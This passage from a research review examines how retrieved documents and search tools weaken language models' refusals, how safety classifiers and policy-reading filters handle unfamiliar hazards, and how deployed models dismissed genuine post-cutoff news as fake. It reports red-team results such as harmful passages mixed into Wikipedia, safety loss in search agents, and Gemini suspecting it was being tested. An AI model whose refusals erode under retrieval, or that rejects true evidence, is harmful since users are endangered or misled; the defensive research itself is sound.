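A model may decline to answer because it is unwilling to help or because it can't find the information. Phi-4, another of the five models, declined the same question for both reasons. It said the subject was inappropriate and suggested where to get support when it had no documents, but when given random gardening articles, it said only that the documents did not cover the subject.

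The second reply looks safe but doesn't reflect any judgement about danger. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a model sort the refusals by reason, and refusals that cited missing information generally became more common with on-topic documents and even more common with random ones. Llama's 0.3% in the last row is therefore mostly due to a lack of usable information.

Likewise, a rise in accurate answers does not prove that a model has become more willing. An accurate answer requires both willingness and the information, and a document changes the second even if it leaves the first alone. Llama's figures illustrate this:

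1. On a separate set of harmless questions, Llama answered 87.8% correctly when it had a document with the answer. Take that as its ability to use a document.
2. It answered 41.3% of the harmful questions accurately with such a document. Dividing 41.3 by 87.8 suggests that it was willing to answer about 47% of them.
3. Suppose that it was equally willing without documents. It would then have scored 6.4% if it already knew the answers to about 14% of the questions.

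Knowing 14% is quite plausible, since the harmless questions were so hard that Llama got only 4.5% of them right without a document. The accuracy figures are consistent with no change in Llama's willingness to answer, so accuracy alone can't show whether retrieval weakens its refusals. The results from safe passages are better evidence, because the model gave unsafe answers that the passages did not contain.

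### Accuracy and judged harm

An accurate answer isn't always harmful, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured harm separately. They ran every answer through three safety classifiers and counted it as unsafe if at least two flagged it. The rates of unsafe answers were lower than the accuracy rates.

They read the accurate answers that the classifiers had not flagged and found two main kinds. Some described historical events or nonviolent crimes, and the classifiers probably should have flagged them. Others gave full details after a disclaimer that the information was for educational purposes. Disclaimers had a similar effect in *SciHazard*, where they halved one judge's harm score without making the content any safer.

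The classifiers also disagreed a lot. Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud and scams, while WildGuard flagged 16.2%. ShieldGemma checks for four kinds of content, and fraud isn't one of them. A classifier could miss a danger that nobody has categorized yet for the same reason.

The pattern was less consistent for judged harm than for accuracy. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when they had a document containing the answer. With on-topic documents, the rates for Gemma, Llama and Ministral were close to or below their rates without documents, while Phi-4's was slightly higher and Qwen-2.5-7B's was clearly higher. In one case, Qwen refused when it had no documents. Given on-topic documents, it wrote that they didn't contain the answer, then explained what to do anyway. With random documents, it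 wrote only that the information was missing.

Qwen's accuracy rose only from 15.9% without documents to 17.3% with on-topic ones, so many of the additional unsafe answers were presumably wrong, or at least different from the article. A wrong answer can still endanger the person who follows it, but it is less useful to someone planning harm.

### Models that run their own searches

A *search agent* is a model that decides when to search, writes its own queries and can search again after reading the results. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how often five models refused 200 unsafe prompts from a test called XSTest, before and after gaining a search tool.

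| Refused | No search | Wikipedia | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 98% | 79% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 81% | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 85% | 89% |

All five models refused less often with search. The open web wasn't consistently worse than Wikipedia, which is a little surprising if dangerous pages cause the drop in refusals. Reminders to consider safety before searching and answering raised refusal rates in most cases but seldom restored them to their level without search. On 250 harmless prompts, Llama's safety score did not change significantly.

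The team then varied how many documents Llama retrieved and how accurate its search program was. One retrieved document caused most of the drop in refusals, and retrieving up to ten documents from each of four searches lowered them only a little further. A search program that found the right documents about three times as often made Llama slightly safer, if anything. Yu and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". They suggest that search shifts the model's task from judging a request to gathering information, or that instructions to retrieve and answer weaken the effect of safety training.

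*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan et al., 2025) compared search agents with models that always received documents. On 313 harmful instructions, Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers 14.3% of the time without documents, 27.3% as a search agent and 51.0% when the software always added search results. The agent probably gave fewer harmful answers than the model that always received results because it could choose not to search. The agents' harmful answers were most common when they had written an unsafe query and least common when they hadn't searched. This correlation doesn't show that searching caused the harmful answers, because a request that a model is inclined to help with could lead to both.

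After the team trained the 7B agent to answer factual questions well, 36.3% of its answers to the harmful instructions were harmful. Filtering out unsafe documents lowered this only to 35.2%.

### The information or the context

These studies disagree about why retrieval makes models less safe. One explanation is that the documents supply harmful information. The other is that searching for or reading documents changes how a model responds to a request, regardless of what they contain.

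Apart from *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the best support for the first explanation comes from an experiment with much more harmful documents. In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) had a model without safety training write a passage for each of 520 harmful requests, then mixed these passages into Wikipedia. With ten retrieved passages in its context, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 67% of the requests. With ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs, the same model's rate was 9.2%. The questions and the number of passages also differed, but the gap is very large, and the contents of the documents are the most likely reason for it.

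Three findings support the second explanation. Unsafe answers followed even safe passages, document filters failed, and Yu and colleagues found that one document is almost as bad as many. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) adds evidence from models' internal states, finding that assigning a model the role of researcher suppresses the signals associated with refusing.

Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "safe". A safety judge can rate a passage safe even though it contains facts that help with a harmful request, like the one about climate denial. An and colleagues count the resulting answer as a case of safe documents causing harm, but the document supplied information. A document filter would also keep such a passage, so the filter's failure to prevent harmful answers doesn't show that the documents' contents are irrelevant.

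The search experiment doesn't rule out the information in the documents as the cause of weaker refusals either. Yu and colleagues measured retrieval quality on a fact-checking dataset, not on the harmful prompts, so we can't tell from a better score there whether the agent found more harmful material. Even when the agent had only a single document, it had looked that document up for the request. The experiment had no condition with random documents, and none in which the agent was told to search but got nothing back.

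"Context" can mean the length of the retrieved documents, their subject, or the instructions that come with them. Length alone is unlikely to weaken refusals, since random documents gave the lowest rates of harm in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. The subject matters for some models, such as Qwen, and much less for others. None of these studies fully isolated the effect of the instructions. The random documents came with an instruction to use only those documents, which gave the model an easy reason not to answer.

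Supplying the answer seems to have the largest effect, and the change of task or subject has a smaller one that varies a lot between models. A cautious developer would have to deal with both, because removing dangerous documents would not address the second.

### Larger models and safety training

Most of these experiments used small open models, and search appears to weaken refusals less in larger ones. Yu and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma 3 with Wikipedia search. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, refused 99% of the XSTest prompts without search and 68% with it. The refusal rate of the 27-billion-parameter version fell from 100% to 94%. On a harder set of 250 harmful web tasks, the largest model's rate still fell from 91% to 70%. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen was about as safe when it ran its own searches as when it didn't search.

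Large commercial models have had less testing of this kind. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left them out because asking the questions would break the providers' terms of service. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, refused 79% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 97% for a model without tools. Operator has many other capabilities, so the difference can't be attributed to retrieval.

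Training can also reduce the problem. Zhan and colleagues trained their 7B agent on factual questions mixed with about 12,000 harmful instructions, rewarding safe answers and safe search queries. Harmful answers on the 313 instructions fell from 36.3% to 0.2%, with no loss of accuracy on factual questions. The trained agent searched in response to 4.9% of those instructions, down from 68.6%, so it had largely learned to recognise them before searching. It learned this from examples of known kinds of harm, as in ordinary refusal training.

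### From known hazards to new ones

All of these experiments used hazards that the models had probably learned about in training. Extending the results to post-cutoff technologies requires several steps of inference, and none of the experiments tested the conclusion.

1. Two things can stop a model from giving harmful help: it may not know enough, or it may refuse.
2. With a new technology, the model starts out knowing almost nothing specific, so its ignorance limits the harm.
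3. A document with the facts removes that limit, as it did for Ministral and for the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.
4. Refusal then has to do all the work, and a model trained on known dangers may not recognise the new one.
5. If it doesn't, it will treat the request like any harmless question about a document.

When Llama-3.1-8B had a document with the answer, it answered 41.3% of the harmful questions and 87.8% of the harmless ones. If it misclassified a new hazard as harmless, its answer rate for questions about that hazard could rise from roughly 41% towards 88%. The same mistake would make little difference for Ministral, which answered 90.7% of the harmful questions and 84.4% of the harmless ones.

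The argument could fail at step 3 or step 4. There may be no document with the necessary facts about a product released last month, in which case the model's ignorance still limits what it can do. If one exists, it may contain words such as "toxic" that prompt the model to refuse, or a warning that makes it more careful. A capable model might also work out the danger from what the product does.

Refusal is the wrong thing to measure for accidents, because the householder with the new battery needs a warning, but these studies mostly counted refusals and harmful answers. The closest evidence concerns agents that retrieve records of their own earlier tasks. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that harmless records could lead an agent to act unsafely, because they described how to carry out an action and the agent repeated it where it was dangerous. One type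 of case involved lighting something in a household. A mounting guide for the battery could plausibly have the same effect, by leading the model to concentrate on the brackets rather than the hazard.

### An experiment that would test the inference

A direct test would compare hazards from before and after a model's knowledge cutoff. Recalled household products would be suitable because their faults are already public and questions about them would give little help to anyone planning harm. A team could pair each product recalled after the cutoff with an older one whose fault was similar in severity and technical difficulty. It would also need harmless new products to detect a model that refuses anything unfamiliar.

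Each question would ask for help with a use that the fault makes dangerous. The model would answer it with no documents, with a document that gives the necessary facts but no warning, with documents on the subject, and with random documents. The instructions and the length of the documents should stay the same wherever possible. A fifth condition would tell the model to search but give it no results, which would separate the effect of the search task from the effect of the documents.

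The team would record whether the model helped, whether it mentioned the danger, and whether any refusal was for safety or for lack of information. If the inference is right, a model given a document with the facts should help without mentioning the danger more often for the new hazards than for the old ones. With 200 questions of each kind, a gap of about 10 percentage points would be enough to rule out chance. Equal rates would suggest that the model recognises new hazards about as well as old ones.

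The new products might be harder to judge even for a model that had read about them. To check, the team could repeat the test a year later on the developer's next model, whose training data would include the recalls. The gap should shrink if missing background knowledge caused it. Any improvement on the old hazards would show how much of the change came from better safety training in general.

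## Studies of retrieved warnings, policies and hazard data

Retrieved documents can make a model less likely to refuse, but the right document might also improve its judgement of what is dangerous. Developers have tried giving models hazard data, labelled examples and written safety policies. Each can raise accuracy a lot, but mostly when someone has already worked out what is dangerous and the system only has to find and apply that conclusion. The hazards of a home battery that went on sale last month may not have been assessed yet.

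### Hazard data for software flaws

Siemens Healthineers, a maker of hospital equipment, has to check newly reported software flaws against about 1,700 products. *CVE-LLM* (Ghosh, von Stockhausen et al., 2025) describes a model that drafts assessments of these flaws for the company's security experts. The model assesses whether a flaw affects a product, gives a reason if it doesn't, writes comments for staff and customers, and adjusts the CVSS severity metrics to the product's setting.

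The system adds hazard data to the prompt in three steps:

1. It takes the notice from the company that supplied the flawed component and identifies the flaw's CVE entry.
2. It follows a link from that entry to the general type of weakness, and from there to CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns.
3. It adds what CAPEC lists for that pattern, including what an attacker needs beforehand and how severe such attacks typically are.

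Other organisations keep these links up to date, so the model can receive information about a flaw that is newer than its training. The team tested the model with and without the CAPEC data. Scores run from 0 to 1. They measure correct labels in the classification tasks and overlap with the experts' wording in the comments.

| Task | With CAPEC data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the flaw affects the product | 0.94 | 0.93 |
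| Reason, if it doesn't | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Comment for staff | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Comment for customers | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Adjusted severity metrics | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The hazard data made almost no difference, probably because the test was too easy. The team randomly split the company's 208,000 assessments into training and test sets. The assessments cover only about 11,000 distinct notices, roughly 19 each, so the model had usually seen the same notice applied to another product in training.

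The results were more encouraging when the team trained the model on data up to April, put it into use in May, and compared its drafts with 10,000 new expert assessments. Ghosh and colleagues report that the CAPEC data had "a significant impact" on unfamiliar notices, showing the gain in graphs without stating its size. Ullah and colleagues cite this system as evidence that information about weaknesses improves agreement with experts, a claim the graphs support better than the test scores do.

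Most of the remaining errors on new notices occurred when nothing linked the notice to an older, similar one. The hazard data therefore seems to help by connecting a new flaw to a similar known one, and to help least when no similar flaw is known.

Retrieval was also no substitute for training on the company's past decisions. Llama 3 70B with retrieved records scored only 0.25 on the yes-or-no question of whether a flaw affected a product. This low score probably reflects trouble with the company's labels as well as poor judgement.

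### When a search finds the wrong record

Retrieval helped much more in *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a test of 1,860 questions that require matching information across security catalogues and reports. None of the questions requires a severity score, but finding the right record is a step towards one. Ten models answered without retrieval, with plain retrieval and with tailored retrieval. Plain retrieval searches with the question's own text. For the tasks below, tailored retrieval first has the model rewrite the question in the catalogue's vocabulary, and splits long passages into separate events.

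| Average score of ten models (maximum 1) | No retrieval | Plain | Tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a flaw to its weakness type | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Match a weakness type to an attack pattern | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Identify the attack techniques in a report | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Identify the weakness types in a report | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The large gains in the top two rows are little evidence of better judgement, because those tasks require one exact entry among hundreds, which a model without a search tool has to recall. The bottom two rows are closer to judging a new product, because the model has to infer the underlying problem from a description of events. Retrieval helped much less on those tasks and sometimes lowered scores. GPT-5's score for identifying attack techniques fell from 0.83 to 0.74 with plain retrieval, because wrongly retrieved entries ended up in its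 answers. Tailored retrieval raised it to 0.90.

Differences in wording caused many of the failures. Security companies call the same group of Russian hackers APT29, Cozy Bear or Nobelium, so a search for one name can miss reports that use another. A search for the battery by its brand name could miss a report that gives only the model number of its cells. With GPT-4o, repeated searching raised the average score for matching catalogue entries only from 0.68 to 0.73, while rewriting the query raised it to 0.98. *CTIFoundry* (2026) notes that the benchmark covers only fixed retrieval pipelines, whereas companies now mostly use agents that investigate in several steps, so current systems may do better.

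Models can answer incorrectly even when retrieval finds the correct evidence. In a sample of 100 questions, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89% with correct evidence, and two small models scored 61%. When the evidence was wrong, GPT-5 still scored 42% by relying on its background knowledge, compared with 18% for the small LLaMA-3-8B. Models have less background knowledge about new products, so misleading documents could cause more errors about them.

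### Looking up chemicals

Some chemistry assistants look up a substance before they help anyone make it. ChemCrow, a 2023 system that gives GPT-4 chemistry tools, checks a requested compound against lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and warns if its structure closely resembles a listed one. It can also retrieve hazard labels from PubChem, a public database. Its developers mainly tested whether the tools made GPT-4 better at chemistry, so their results don't show how much the look-up improves its judgement of danger.

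A look-up like this should work well for a known explosive. But if the battery's maker names a new solvent in the electrolyte, the solvent won't be on a list of weapons, and PubChem may have no hazard label for it because nobody has submitted test results. If the software reports only that it found no hazards, the model can't distinguish an untested solvent from one that passed its tests. The software should report "no data" and "no hazard found" as different results.

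The structural comparison works without a label, but it has the same limits as read-across and covers only one kind of danger. The solvent could be flammable without resembling any chemical weapon, and a DNA synthesiser has no molecular structure to compare.

### Labelled examples

A developer can also supply examples that people have marked as safe or unsafe. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) at Meta built an early system of this kind to screen requests to AI image generators and similar products. For each request, the system retrieves the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, with a short explanation of each label. A fine-tuned Llama model then classifies the request. Adding examples to the collection takes minutes to hours, while retraining a classifier usually takes days to weeks.

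The team tested this on I2P++, a dataset unlike the one used for training, and measured how well the system ranked unsafe requests above safe ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The score rose from 0.229 with the original examples to 0.791 after the team added 1,691 new ones without retraining the system.

That improvement probably overstates how well the method would handle a new danger. The new examples came from I2P++ and one other test dataset, so they closely matched the test. In I2P++, the safe items are captions of ordinary photographs and the unsafe ones are prompts for image generators, so the system may partly have learned to tell captions from prompts.

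Even a small collection helped. On a harder version of the test, which also included misspelled and otherwise disguised requests, 212 new examples raised the average score from 0.235 to 0.501, and all 1,691 raised it to 0.677. But no one can label examples until someone has recognised the danger. *LiSA* (2026) adapts a fixed safety filter from occasional user reports to shorten that delay, though a user still has to notice the problem first.

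Chen and colleagues also swapped the labels on the stored examples to see whether the system would follow them. It changed its verdict to "unsafe" for 99.5% of the safe requests, but to "safe" for only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. The team attributes the difference to Llama's safety training, which had already covered the unsafe subjects.

This is useful for new hazards, because the system readily treats something harmless-looking as dangerous once a person has labelled it so. It would follow a mistaken label just as readily, so one wrong label on a harmless software package could cause false alarms for every package like it.

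*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, built for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu to moderate hostile posts about men and women. It replaces the classifier with a vote among past cases. The system retrieves the 16 cases most similar to a new post, and each counts as a vote for its own label only if its similarity meets a threshold, which varies from case to case. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer.

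The team tested the system on a policy change that altered the correct labels of 10,000 of 50,000 posts. With the labels of its past cases updated, the system's average recall (the share of posts in each category that it identified) fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%. A fine-tuned model's recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%, and Class-RAG's fell from 78.6% to 66.1%.

Here, the rules changed but the posts didn't, and experts had already decided how the new rules applied to them. A post-cutoff technology such as the battery presents nearly the reverse problem, because the product is new and the rule against fire hazards is unchanged. Sending unfamiliar cases to a person is a good idea but might not help with the battery, because past requests to mount sound batteries would probably be similar enough to qualify and would count as votes for "safe".

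Retraining on new examples can also work well. The safety filter in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) scored 21.56 out of 100 on a new kind of misinformation about national territory, and 98.98 two versions later. Retraining takes longer than adding examples to a library, and neither can start until people have recognised and labelled the new threat.

### Policies read at the time of the request

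A written policy can cover hazards that nobody has seen yet, which labelled examples can't do directly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) introduced two open-weight models that take a developer's policy and a text as input, reason from the policy, and label the text. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI recommends these models when developers have too few examples to train an ordinary classifier, as they would with a new hazard.

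Training such a model requires many different policies, so that it learns to apply whichever one it receives instead of memorising a single set of rules. The training data for *GSPR* (2025), another policy-reading classifier, contains 167 policies in 19 sets of categories. Giving the model a policy changes its task. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) uses the example of hate speech, where the model has to decide only whether a post violates the hate speech policy, not whether the post is hate speech.

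Evidence is mixed on whether reading a policy improves a model's accuracy. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models beat both GPT-5 and the original gpt-oss models on an internal test with several policies, although classifiers trained on large labelled datasets could still do better on some complex risks. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage on eight test sets covering familiar kinds of harm. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model averaged 82% accuracy, compared with 83% for the ordinary gpt-oss model of the same size with a standard judging prompt. Both results could be right, because a model that already knows what counts as harmful gains little from a policy that repeats it.

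CourtGuard, the team's system, averaged 87% with the same gpt-oss model. It retrieves passages from policy documents and has one copy of the model argue that a response is dangerous while another defends it. A third copy judges the debate.

One test gives some idea of how the system handles an unfamiliar policy. The team replaced the safety policy with one about vandalism on Wikipedia, and the system correctly classified 90 of 100 edits without retraining. With so few edits, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%. The policy was new to the system, but the edits came from a 2010 collection, and the underlying model had almost certainly read about vandalism in training. The result shows that a model can apply a new rule to a familiar subject. It doesn't show how well a model would apply a rule it already knows to a post-cutoff technology.

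CourtGuard's scoring method shows how a policy can even hinder the detection of new dangers. The judge scores a response from 1 to 3 for policy violations and from 1 to 3 for practical danger, then adds the two scores. A total of 5 or 6 means "unsafe", and 4 means "borderline". If the policy doesn't cover a new danger, the first score will probably be 1. The total then can't exceed 4, so the system can't rate the response "unsafe", however dangerous it is.

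A more general policy would avoid that gap but still would not give the model the facts it needs. Suppose a policy forbids helping anyone install equipment that gives off flammable gas in an enclosed space. The rule covers the faulty battery in the cupboard, but the model can't apply it without information that the battery gives off such gas.

Developers could base policies on facts available to the model. A rule might require the model to ask about ventilation and escape routes whenever a user wants to install a large battery indoors, whatever its chemistry. Another could require it to mention that it found no independent tests. Such rules would produce some unnecessary questions, but they would apply even if nobody had discovered the fault.

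*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) uses a design that could test such rules. It gives a safety filter the full policy for a task, rules extracted from other tasks, or general safety guidance, and judges the filter by the same underlying rules each time. Repeating this comparison on recalled products would show how far general guidance can replace a specific warning.

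### What a missing warning is worth

Hazard data usually appears after a product is released, so a model will often retrieve documents that contain no warning. A missing warning is less reassuring when the source often omits real dangers. An independent reviewer has fewer reasons to omit them than the maker does.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the source matters. Suppose that 10% of new products like the battery are dangerous in the way the user wants to use them. Helping with a safe product brings a benefit of 1, and helping with a dangerous one causes a harm of 20. Declining brings neither. If q is the chance that the product is dangerous, helping is worthwhile when:

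(1 − q) × 1 > q × 20

This is true only when q is below 1/21, or 4.8%. At 10%, the model should not simply help.

Now suppose that the model reads a document and finds no warning. Let p be the chance of danger beforehand and m the share of real dangers that the source omits. If the source never warns of a danger that doesn't exist, the chance of danger afterwards is:

q = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If makers' documents omit 60% of real dangers and independent reviews omit 10%, the results are as follows.

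| What the model finds | Dangers omitted | Chance of danger | Below 4.8%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | – | 10% | No |
| Maker's documents without a warning | 60% | 6.3% | No |
| Independent reviews without a warning | 10% | 1.1% | Yes |

Of 1,000 such products, 100 would be dangerous. The makers' documents contain no warning for 60 of the dangerous products or for any of the 900 safe ones. A model that helped with all 960 would bring a benefit of 900 and cause a harm of 1,200. Independent reviews lack warnings for only 10 of the dangerous products, so helping whenever they contain no warning would bring the same benefit and cause a harm of 200. Benefit and harm would be equal if 45 dangerous products had no warning. Under these assumptions, a source has to report more than 55% of dangers before the absence of a warning justifies helping.

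The 1.1% figure applies only if independent reviews exist and the model has read them. If nobody has published a review, the chance of danger stays at 10%, and a model that uses 1.1% anyway will underestimate it by a factor of about nine.

Reading both sources helps further if they miss dangers independently. Both would then omit a danger 6% of the time, and the chance that a danger exists when neither mentions it would fall to 0.7%. But reviewers often work from the maker's specifications. If reviewers miss a danger only when the maker has also omitted it, the chance is still 1.1%, and reading the maker's documents as well doesn't help.

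Real manuals also warn about many remote dangers, contrary to the formula's assumption. If a manual warns that almost any use could cause a fire, its warning is weak evidence about this particular battery. The model also won't have the true omission rates, although it is reasonable to assume that a sales page omits more than a laboratory report.

A model can also help while advising caution. It could explain how to mount the battery and add that it found no independent tests, that some batteries give off flammable gas, and that a cupboard under the stairs is a bad place for one. If this advice halved the expected harm from 20 to 10, helping would be worthwhile up to a 9.1% chance of danger, and the maker's silence would then be enough to justify it. Such advice would do little to reduce the harm from someone who wanted a DNA synthesiser to build a virus, so the threshold there would stay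 at about 4.8%.

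## How deployed models handle things newer than their training data

A recall notice improves a model's judgement only if the model treats the notice as genuine. Deployed models have sometimes dismissed accurate recent information as an error or a fake, even when their context contained good evidence for it.

### Recent facts that models rejected

The best-known case involves Gemini 3, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried a day before Google released it on 18 November 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), the model kept telling him that the year was 2024, the year its training data ended. He showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results from 2025, and it called them fabricated. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025) quotes a post in which Karpathy wrote that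 the model listed "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were fake. He then noticed that Google search was off. Once he switched it on, the model accepted the date.

Gemini 3 rejected evidence from the user and accepted similar evidence from its own search. This is partly reasonable, because anyone can forge a screenshot. But without a search tool, the model also can't check a recall notice that a householder pastes in for their new battery.

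Search was available in the next well-known case, but it did not always prevent errors. On 3 January 2026, the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes a test that WIRED ran that morning on the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and on the AI search service Perplexity. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied the capture. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, writes that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake.

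WIRED attributed ChatGPT's wrong answer to its knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version WIRED used. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) instead attributes it to the automatic system that decides when to search. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. CJR's explanation is probably right, although the comparison rests on one question asked on two days, and far more news coverage existed by the second.

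A Perplexity spokesperson said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and spent less computing power on it, so the answer may have relied on old data. The reply dated its information to late 2025 but still suggested that reports of the capture came from misinformation. A question about a startling new danger could presumably trigger the same kind of filter.

A model may not accept what it finds, even when its search succeeds. Republic World (2026) reported on 5 January that ChatGPT had drawn on news articles about the capture but described them as speculative. Gemini, Perplexity and xAI's Grok confirmed the event. The Tow Center got a correct answer from ChatGPT the same day, so the wording of the question or the user's settings may have made the difference.

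*Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from February 2026, examines the reasoning that Gemini 3.0 Pro writes before it replies, and gives an example of what can happen between the search and the answer. Of these cases, it is the closest to a post-cutoff technology, because one question was about new products. Asked which language models were the most advanced, Gemini searched, found GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, and described them in its reasoning as "fictional projections", although both were real. On another question, it concluded that accurate news reports were "almost certainly simulated" and that somebody was testing it.

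The author adds that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer despite the doubts in its reasoning. One commenter wondered whether the doubts were a side effect of training against *prompt injection*, where instructions hidden in a document are meant to take over the model. If that guess is right, making a model more willing to accept surprising documents could also make it easier to attack.

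Users of Google's developer forum have reported similar problems:

- In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), the model put dates in 2025 down to a faulty clock on the user's computer.
- In *Time craziness from the past* (2025), the user gave Gemini 2.5 a link to a website that shows the current date. It claimed to have read "May 2024" there, and then called a screenshot of the real date hypothetical.
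- A user called raoul (2026), in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, showed a model a picture of a log with a date in 2026. The model assumed that the log had a bug.

The log is the most worrying of the three. Suppose the home battery's control unit logs overheating last Tuesday and the householder pastes in the log. A model that treats the date as impossible might help correct the unit's clock without addressing the overheating.

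The problem persisted into the spring. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a personal blog post, includes an account from 22 April of ChatGPT repeatedly denying that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York, more than a hundred days after he took office.

These anecdotes show that such failures happen, but not how often, because people post strange replies and not ordinary ones. The forum posts and the blog seldom give the settings, including whether search was on. Developers have also replaced many of these models. A newer model with a later cutoff will accept last year's facts but may make the same mistake about this year's.

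### Tests of a model's sense of time

Telling a model the date changes its answers about the date, but may not change how it handles text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, measures the year a model treats as current in two ways. One is to ask the model what year it is. The other is to give it the start of a sentence, such as "In 2027 there", and check whether the next word is more likely to be in the past tense ("was") or in the present or future ("is", "will"). The model's implied current year is the first year for which the past tense is less likely.

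For 13 models that had not yet been trained for chat, the implied year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The perplexity method from *Dated Data* was off by 2.71 years on the same models.

The team then told chat models that it was a particular year, repeating this for all 351 years from 1900 to 2250.

| Model | Stated the given year | Tenses matched the given year |
|---|---|---|
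| OLMo2-1B, trained with a date in its prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The last column overstates the problem for everyday use, because most of the given years were decades or centuries from the true one, while a deployed model usually has to adjust by only a year or two. OLMo2-1B's verb tenses matched the given year when it was 2029, but implied 2024 when it was 2041. Choosing a verb tense is also very different from deciding whether a recall notice is real.

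The year a model gives comes largely from the later phase of training. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in the training examples from that phase, the model gave the year as 2223. A model that keeps answering 2024 may be repeating a pattern from its training examples, which would explain why a few screenshots didn't change its answer. A reply on Google's forum suggests writing the date in the prompt. This doesn't always work, because Gemini 3.0 Pro had the date in its prompt in February and treated it as further evidence of a test.

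A date may also be missing, as it often is from a product page. The Stanford team tested models on 29 undated phrases that named events from 2010 to 2028, such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there". Two sizes of OLMo2 favoured the past tense throughout, even for events that had not happened, and showed no sign of separating past events from later ones. The phrasing may have encouraged the past tense, and these are small models, so the result is weak evidence about leading chatbots.

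Other tests measure how often a model declines to answer questions about events after its cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues found rates from 13% for Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *TiEBe* (2025), most models declined far more questions about 2023 to 2025 than about earlier years, though Sabiá-3 also declined unusually many about events before its cutoff. Declining is safer than inventing an answer, but a model that declines reliably could still reject good evidence, such as a genuine news report.

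A model that denies knowing about an event may still know about it, because its stated cutoff can be earlier than its actual one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that stuck to its stated cutoff and denied knowing of any event from November 2023 onward.

What a model relies on when it can't check a claim is the subject of a test in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026). The researchers first asked a model about 20 events and excluded the 12 it knew about. They then gave it 800 false claims, written by AI, about the other eight. For each claim, the model gave a verdict and chose one of four reasons for it. The researchers used 240 of these claims in their main evaluation:

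| Reason the model gave | Claims |
|---|---|
| General knowledge of the subject | 122 |
| No reliable basis | 108 |
| The claim resembled a known type of conspiracy theory | 9 |
| Specific facts from training | 1 |

The model's stated reasons may not match how it reached its verdicts. General knowledge works well for rejecting a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips, but badly for judging a true event that nobody expected, such as the capture of a president. Since all 240 claims were false, a model that rejected anything surprising would have done well on them. The evaluation added only 40 true claims, so such a model would still have scored well overall.

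### What Anthropic tells Claude

Developers try to prevent these failures with a *system prompt*, instructions that the model receives at the start of a conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026, version dated 9 November) gives the model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of May 2026. It tells Claude to answer as a well-informed person from that month would when talking to someone from the current date. Without search, Claude "neither confirms nor denies" later claims that it can't verify, and points the user to web search. A model that followed this rule would have told WIRED that it couldn't know whether Maduro had been captured.

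The prompt also includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The notice is Claude Opus 5's only possible source for these events, and it instructs the model to confirm them and not deny them.

Simon Willison explains on his weblog that the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president. The model's training data included Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, so without this notice the model would treat his presidency as the same false claim. Anthropic removed the notice for Opus 4.7, which has a knowledge cutoff of January 2026.

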